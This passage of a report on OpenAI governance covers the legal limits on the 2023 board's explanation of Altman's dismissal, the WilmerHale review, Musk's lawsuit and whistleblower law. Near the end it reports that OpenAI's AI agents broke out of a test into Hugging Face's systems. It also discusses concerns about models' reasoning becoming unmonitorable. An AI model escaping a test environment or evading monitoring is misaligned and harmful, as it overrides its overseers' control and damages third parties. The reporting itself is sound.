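A board that wants to explain itself faces several legal limits. One is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers for the purpose of getting advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The directors could therefore have disclosed that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, whatever their lawyers had told them about it. The claim that Altman misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo is harder to disclose, because proving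 it might mean publishing the department's actual advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so its board can waive it, but opponents in a lawsuit may then demand related documents.

Employees who complain about a manager also have reason to want privacy, and some will speak only in confidence. Leaving out their names may not be enough to protect them. Only a few executives worked closely with Altman, so an accurate description of a private conversation could have identified Murati to him and the other executives. A board can ask a source for permission to disclose, describe a pattern without the incidents that would identify the source, or rely on other evidence.

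Defamation law gives directors more room to explain a dismissal than they might expect. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts that the speaker has not disclosed. An opinion is generally safer if the speaker accurately states the facts behind it. On that reasoning, adding two or three provable examples to the statement that Altman "was not consistently candid" would not obviously have made it riskier. California also protects statements made without malice to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, which would probably have covered a private briefing for OpenAI's executives.

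Individual directors have less freedom to disclose information than the board does. They generally owe the organisation confidentiality about its deliberations, so a director who disagrees with the board's silence usually cannot publish the minutes. A settlement can add a promise not to discuss the deliberations. The board can authorise a statement, but its members lose that power when they resign.

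Within these limits, the board could have issued a statement describing the incidents its directors knew about first-hand, acknowledging that the board was withholding others to protect employees, and promising an independent review. The complaints of psychological abuse and the GPT-4 Turbo allegation would have had to wait for the sources' consent or an outside investigator. This would not have satisfied everybody, but it would have given the staff claims they could check.

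### Explaining a decision to people with no right to reasons

Disclosure duties set what a board must give a particular audience and by when, but they don't identify whose support the board needs. OpenAI's staff letter came on the Monday after the dismissal, when a listed company would still have had four days to file its Form 8-K and OpenAI's tax return was almost a year away. Neither filing would have been directed specifically to employees, although employees could make the decision fail.

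Legal filings also contain different information from what employees want. Foley & Lardner read the phrase "deliberative review process" in OpenAI's announcement as a signal that the directors had met their duty of care. That might matter to a judge, but employees wanted to know what Altman had done and whether colleagues they trusted believed it. The firm argues that because the board had no clear communication plan, employees and investors filled the gap with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" while Altman and his allies took over the story on social media.

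It recommends that boards consult lawyers, bankers and public relations advisers before a decision of this size. That is sensible, though law firms stand to gain from such advice. Each extra adviser would also have made it harder to keep the plan from Altman. The directors needed Murati's support more than any adviser's, and no disclosure rule would have prompted them to secure it before acting.

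## Did the later investigation and trial supply an account?

The directors who dismissed Altman could no longer speak for OpenAI after they resigned, but they had secured an outside investigation as part of the settlement. The law firm WilmerHale finished it in March 2024, and OpenAI published the firm's conclusions with almost none of the evidence. Two years later, many of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The trial made a great deal of evidence public but ended without any finding on that evidence.

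### What makes an investigation credible

An organisation commissions an independent investigation when people would not believe its own account of a dispute. Outside lawyers usually collect documents, interview witnesses and report to directors who had no part in the events. If they do this well, people who never see the evidence have some reason to rely on the result.

How much reason there is to trust an investigation's findings depends partly on who hired the investigators, since the client decides what they examine and what to do with the results. A law firm also cannot compel anyone to testify, and employees may hold back when describing someone who is still their boss. For outsiders, publication matters most, because they can check a full report against the evidence it contains but have to trust whoever wrote a summary.

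Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, noted in a Verge interview (*Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*) that WilmerHale's published reports on Enron and WorldCom ran to hundreds of pages. It is a little unfair to compare OpenAI with those companies, because both were already bankrupt when the reports came out and had much less to protect.

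### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors on the special committee that oversaw the review, had taken no part in the dismissal, but they owed their seats to the settlement. Altman had proposed them to Microsoft's executives, and the outgoing directors had also agreed to them. The committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. A finding that Altman should go could have set off the same crisis. There is no evidence that this risk influenced the lawyers or the committee, but it gave the committee a strong reason to hope the review would find that Altman should stay.

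WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews in three months, according to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024. The interviewees included former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. The firm examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified itself.

*An OA update*, a forum post from shortly before the review ended, reports hearsay that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and were looking narrowly at the firing. The claim about scope conflicts with OpenAI's description. The lack of confidentiality would matter more, if true, because employees were giving evidence about a chief executive who was back in charge.

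WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to his dismissal. It also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These two findings are compatible, because a board is often free to dismiss a chief executive without being required to. They don't settle whether dismissing Altman was a good decision, or even whether he had misled anyone.

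WilmerHale also concluded that the old directors' public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and rationales. This supports the view that their stated reason, Altman's lack of candour, was their real one, but it does not establish that they were right about him. OpenAI described no incident in the summary and did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

OpenAI was much more specific about the directors' mistakes. It said they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's later testimony about how little he had checked supports much of this criticism.

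WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because it was moving too fast. Nor had they acted over its finances or over what it had told investors and customers. Readers could not have learned from the summary that several of the incidents McCauley later confirmed under oath involved safety reviews.

### The missing report

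OpenAI never released a written report, and there may not have been one. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. But Farrow said that those responsible "kept it out of writing" and that only a press release of about 800 words emerged. OpenAI's wording fits his account fairly well, since it mentions that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but makes no mention of a written report.

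Lawyers sometimes prefer oral briefings because an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain written records. Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the review ended. It is not known whether the lawsuit affected the decision. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report.

The lack of a document has also led to a dispute about what OpenAI's newer directors know. The New Yorker reported that Altman recalled the new directors receiving oral briefings on the details of the investigation, but that someone involved disputed this. If Altman is wrong, some of the directors responsible for supervising him may have known little more than the public did. Without a written record, knowledge of the investigation can also be lost when directors leave. Summers, one of the special committee's two members, resigned from the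 board in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### OpenAI's defence and the former directors' answer

On the day OpenAI published the summary, Altman rejoined the board, and Taylor announced that the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described the board as trying to move past the episode. On a call with reporters, Taylor said his predecessors had acted in good faith and called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust".

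Toner and McCauley responded that day with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. In May 2024 they repeated their criticism in the Economist, where Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept the claims. They said both women had given the review ample input and the committee had considered it carefully.

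In a statement that month responding to Toner's podcast interview, Taylor also said that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. This is a good reason to think that OpenAI could not have kept going without Altman in November 2023, but it is a poor answer to Toner's allegations, because most of the signatories had never seen the evidence.

The more convincing part of OpenAI's defence is that the committee heard both sides and had access to far more evidence than any outsider. But readers can give this only limited weight because they cannot tell which allegations WilmerHale accepted.

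### How Musk's lawsuit reached the dismissal

Musk dropped his first suit, in California state court, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman from leadership, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charity.

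In a filing that April, OpenAI (2026) said that only four of Musk's 26 original claims remained. The court had dismissed three derivative claims because Musk had no legal standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that he then dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's donations had created no such trust and that he had no standing to enforce one. Musk answered that a statute allowed him to sue because OpenAI and Altman had solicited his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

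Musk's lawyers used Altman's dismissal to attack his honesty and his commitment to the mission, but the court did not have to decide whether the board should have dismissed him. During discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, the lawyers obtained much of what the old board had kept private.

| When | What became public |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Sutskever's deposition, including his account of the memo |
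| January 2026 | Depositions from Toner, McCauley and others |
| April and May 2026 | Testimony from Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Murati, Nadella and Taylor; Altman's texts with Murati and with Microsoft's executives; the document that ended Altman's employment; Brockman's journal |

Brockman wrote in an early journal entry that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

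Opposing lawyers can challenge sworn testimony in public, which gives it an advantage over a summary. But lawyers also choose the questions, and they want to win the case rather than write a balanced history. Some questions were only partly answered. For instance, Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports testimony that the board had followed bad legal advice when it fired Altman. The experts Atkins consulted thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

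### The expert on nonprofit governance

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain what a nonprofit board should do. He testified that one of a board's most important tasks is to select and evaluate the chief executive, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of events at OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked for his opinion on assumed facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

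Schizer's testimony was the closest the trial came to an expert defence of the dismissal, but it depended entirely on Molo's version of the facts. Schizer could say that a board would be right to act on those facts, but could not confirm that they were true.

Much of Schizer's testimony concerned money. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring, without adequately assessing what it received in return. On cross-examination, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, said Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Jackson pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done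 its job.

Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, and had never testified as an expert before. Experts' fees are routine and do not make Schizer wrong, though jurors could reasonably consider them. Jackson's objections were stronger against Schizer's views on the Microsoft deals than against his views on candour, since nobody needs to understand AI to know that a board relies on accurate information.

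Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified that it is "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, which are often much bigger than the parent. AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand* reports his example of the Mozilla Foundation and the company behind the Firefox browser. His testimony weakens the complaint that OpenAI's structure was improper in itself, but does not address whether its board could supervise its chief executive.

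### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so his filing date made August 2021 the approximate cut-off. OpenAI argued that he had long known about its plans, since it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. The jurors sided with OpenAI.

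The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Molo said there had been no finding on breach of charitable trust. The verdict form supports Molo because, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had deceived the 2023 board.

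Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his lawyers still planned to in mid-June, according to The Next Web (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. DW reports that Gonzalez Rogers thought an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh also says such appeals are rarely possible. Even if Musk won an appeal, the court would probably rule only on whether he could sue, and a new trial would still be about his donations.

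### The cost of learning the reasons from a lawsuit

WilmerHale was in a good position to decide which allegations were true, and OpenAI could have published the firm's findings in March 2024 with the names of vulnerable witnesses removed. Instead, people who want to know must compare depositions, text messages and trial reports for themselves. They can be fairly confident about what the directors believed and did, but they have much less help in deciding whether Altman's explanations for particular incidents were reasonable.

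The delay also made the information less useful. Toner outlined the reasons six months after the dismissal, but the details given under oath took more than two years to emerge. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and employees and the public had had to form their views of it without most of the evidence. At the time of the verdict, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

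Disclosure through a lawsuit was also hard on witnesses. The old board had tried to protect Murati, but her overnight texts with Altman became trial exhibits. An investigator can describe a complaint without naming the complainant, but a litigant often benefits from showing exactly who said what.

The public learned all this largely by chance. Musk was rich enough to pay for the case, had donated enough to have an arguable claim, and owned a competing AI company that stood to benefit if he won. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the result as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. OpenAI had asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had sued too late. She refused because the dates were in dispute. If they had been a little clearer, nobody would have testified in court.

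## What protects staff who speak up or complain?

Lawsuits like Musk's are rare, and most warnings about an AI lab have to come from people who work there. American law now protects some of them when they report a catastrophic danger to the government or their own managers. It gives them very little protection when they talk to outside experts, journalists or the public. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over that kind of contact.

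### The exit agreements of May 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign papers promising never to criticise it. The papers also forbade them to reveal that this non-disparagement clause existed.

OpenAI enforced the promise through employees' equity. When they joined, staff agreed to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days of leaving, and the company could cancel their vested units if they did not. The release OpenAI gave them when they left contained the non-disparagement clause, so they had to choose between their right to criticise the company and equity they had already earned.

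An employee with a typical package of $2 million over four years who left after three would have had about $1.5 million in vested units at the original valuation, and more if OpenAI's value had risen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. The contract also let the company exclude former employees from tender offers, so those who kept their units could still be unable to sell them for cash.

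Altman responded within a day or so that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the cancellation power and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, but he had still approved them. OpenAI's never having used the power is only limited reassurance, because the threat alone could persuade people to sign.

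Later that month, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause was mutual. It also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. According to a report reposted by CapEdge, Altman confirmed that summer that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the cancellation provisions.

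By then, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had also filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities violations, including through confidentiality agreements, and the SEC has enforced it against private companies. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC, and an employee worried about an unsafe model would usually have no securities violation to report.

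### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter on 4 June 2024 under the title "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those, including all four who were still there, signed anonymously. The other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

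- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would let them raise such concerns publicly as well, provided they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

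The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, for example, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. In 2024 no American statute required a lab to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a researcher who thought the lab had skipped an essential test might have no violation to report, even if they could describe the danger in detail.

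The fourth principle was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let individual safety staff decide when to release a lab's secrets, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also thought it would damage trust between safety staff and their colleagues. The signatories had partly anticipated this. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and claimed a right to go public only until then or if the process failed. But they did not say who would judge whether it had failed. In practice the employee would have to, so Achiam's objection still applies.

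### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addressed part of the letter by adding a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. The chapter prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, or from using a contract or policy to prevent one.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a recruiter or salesperson who happens to see an alarming email. The act does not protect outside contractors. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they were removed from the bill before it passed.

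The act protects disclosures about two things. The first is a breach of the act itself, such as a developer ignoring its published safety framework. The second is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This closes some of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories described. But the threshold is very high, because a catastrophic risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A model that gives thousands of users bad medical advice would be unlikely to qualify.

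Protection also depends on who receives the report. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. More precisely, the internal recipients are anyone with authority over the employee and any covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, members of the public or independent safety organisations.

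Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to CalMatters, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is an easier test than the "reasonable cause" required for protection against retaliation. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee who reported a concern every month and give summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive the part of the summary that covers it.

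The quarterly summaries are an improvement for boards. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on chance remarks and private screenshots for much of what they knew. But the act entitles only the developer's own directors to receive the summaries. At a lab with a hybrid structure, the nonprofit's directors qualify only if they also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they have no right to the summaries under the act.

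If a covered employee sues, the employee must show that the protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. Without this demanding standard, a company could defeat most claims by pointing to a minor rule the employee had broken. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

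Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited SB 53 with protecting internal reports, requiring a secure channel and making companies post notices of employees' rights, but was critical of its protections overall. The act covers only a short list of employees. This weakness matters less than it seems because SB 53 created new legal duties, and the older section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or to a superior. A recruiter who reported that the developer had lied in a safety report would therefore have some protection under the older statute. The recruiter would lack that protection only when reporting a danger that broke no law.

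These rules would have given Mira Murati little protection in 2023. Her complaints were mostly about Altman's management, and whistleblower law does not generally protect an executive who tells the board that the chief executive is chaotic or dishonest with colleagues. Her screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo might count as a protected disclosure today if skipping a review breached a published framework.

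It is also uncertain whether the law protected the staff who signed the letter of November 2023. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors. It often doesn't cover protests about who should run a company, unless the choice of manager directly affects working conditions. In practice, the signatories were protected because nearly all the staff had signed, and OpenAI could not dismiss them all at once.

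### The federal bill and European law

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee and was still there in mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. There is no sign that it had moved by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it, so its supporters will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

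The bill is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, without requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let someone steal the technology. According to LegisLetter, workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

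Employees could not sign away their rights under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That provision is aimed at agreements like OpenAI's. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and secrecy agreements as the reason for the bill. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the labor committee in support. Even if the bill passed, an employee who took a warning to a journalist or an outside laboratory would still take a large risk.

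The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people and, in some circumstances, public disclosures. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. They may report internally or go straight to a public authority. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

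Under the EU's AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Like California's older statute, the directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A researcher can therefore describe a neglected danger as a likely breach, which was impossible in California in 2024.

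The directive may do little for someone employed in San Francisco by an American company. It works through each member state's employment law, so a Californian employee who complained to the AI Office might have trouble getting a European court to reverse a dismissal in California. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher in Dublin or Paris would be much better protected. Both companies also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which commits them not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The code is voluntary and does not give employees a right to sue.

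### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some promises that go further than American law. OpenAI released its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after the exit agreements and the SEC complaint embarrassed the company. Employees can report concerns to managers, legal or human resources staff, or anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. They do not need permission to contact government agencies, and the company promises not to retaliate against them.

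The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company manages dangerous capabilities, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, protection from retaliation, and a route for taking reports to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to make anyone hide the existence of such a clause. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

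| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | *Raising Concerns Policy*, October 2024 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 version |
| Subject of reports | Breaches of law or company policy, including on safety | Breaches of the scaling policy |
| Anonymous channel | A hotline | A process leading to the responsible executive, with a route to the board |
| Criticism after leaving | Standard non-disparagement clause dropped, unless the promise is mutual | No clause may block public safety concerns |

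Anthropic's wording on public criticism is clearer than OpenAI's, while OpenAI's reporting policy covers a wider range of subjects. But each company wrote its own promises and can rewrite them, and an employee who thinks the company has broken one would usually have to rely on a statute or an ordinary contract claim. The policies also mainly cover reports to the company or the government. They help less with a common situation in AI safety, where a researcher talks every week to experts at other organisations as part of the job and has to judge in each conversation how much to tell them.

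### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a security incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead the programme that prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

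They also wanted AI companies to keep their models "monitorable", so that people can read a model's written reasoning and spot harmful plans. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's new Astra model that might make this harder. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an inquiry. That month its security team called the three to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of using disappearing messages to pass details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

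OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on or about 1 October. The Journal broke the story that day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised the Journal's report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety group. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

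On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these bodies oversee safety there. The table lists the accusations alongside their replies. OpenAI has not published a list of its reasons, so several of the accusations are known only because the researchers repeated them.

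| Accusation | Where it comes from | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| They leaked to The Information | Press accounts of the inquiry | They were not the source and do not know who was. The article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Korbak, on what OpenAI told him orally | Close contact was part of his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation |
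| Balesni shared too much with outside safety groups | Balesni's account of his dismissal | He kept his managers informed, believed senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang read an executive's email | Wang, on what OpenAI told her | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
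| They shared a memo meant for the board | Rumours inside OpenAI | Nobody had put this to them, and it rests on a mistaken assumption |

OpenAI itself, rather than the three bodies the researchers had written to, replied the next morning. It said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) adds that OpenAI claimed to have found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also praised their work.

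Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also told Fortune about a "pattern of misconduct" involving several violations. OpenAI did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the July incident. Korbak said he received his explanation only orally, at a meeting with the head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out.

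Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after investigating how they handled information. The researchers do not deny that Korbak talked to METR extensively, that Balesni sent edited material to people outside the company, or that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. But they deny that any of this involved giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders, or broke the rules as people at OpenAI understood them at the time.

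The most important point in dispute is the motive. Balesni, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, believes OpenAI dismissed them because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. That is his inference, and he has an obvious interest in it. But OpenAI also has an interest in describing the dismissals as a matter of document handling, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company's statement was no more specific about the reasons. The disappearing messages do not settle the question. Using them is consistent with hiding a leak, but many people in the field use them routinely, and they leave little evidence for either side.

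OpenAI's explanation, like the board's 2023 notice about Altman, made a general accusation without giving an example. Privacy is a fairly weak reason for withholding one here, because the three former employees had already published their own accounts and complained that they weren't told enough. They wrote that their former colleagues are left "guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal.

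OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October about the three, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December, and a letter from individual members, unlike a committee's subpoena, does not oblige it to give one.

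### Would the law have covered them?

If OpenAI's version is accurate, whistleblower law probably did not protect the researchers. If they gave confidential designs to Greenblatt or anyone else outside the company, the recipient was not on SB 53's list. Federal trade secret law also has a whistleblower exception, but it covers only confidential disclosures made to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither METR nor Redwood Research is a government body, so a researcher who described a danger to them could have no protection even if the researcher was right.

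The researchers' own account does not obviously help them either. They say that talking to outside experts was authorised work and that they shared nothing confidential. If so, they did nothing wrong, but they were not whistleblowing in the legal sense. Employment in California is generally at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for any lawful reason, even a bad or mistaken one, or for no reason. Dismissing an employee for doing authorised work too openly may therefore be unfair but legal.

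Inspecting their phones was probably lawful too. California restricts employers' demands to see personal messages, but exempts material that an employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

They would have a better claim if they could point to warnings they gave inside OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni, at least, were probably covered employees, since their work involved assessing models for dangerous behaviour. In their letter, they wrote that Balesni had discussed limits on unmonitorable models with executives and board members, some of whom would count as recipients under SB 53. He would still have to show that he had described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. A general warning about the industry's direction might not be enough.

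Casar's letter describes a warning that comes closer. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the July incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They did not identify the two as any of the dismissed researchers. An employee who gave that warning, and could connect it to a promise in OpenAI's published safety framework, would have a plausible claim if dismissed for it. If the employee showed that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing proof that it would have dismissed the person anyway for mishandling information. To prove that, it would have to produce the details it has so far withheld.

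None of this would protect the next researcher whose job includes talking to METR. A contract or written policy could protect that researcher more directly than current statutes by stating what staff may share with outside evaluators, through which channels and with whose approval. The three asked for such rules in their letter. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and the rules would fit naturally in those contracts.

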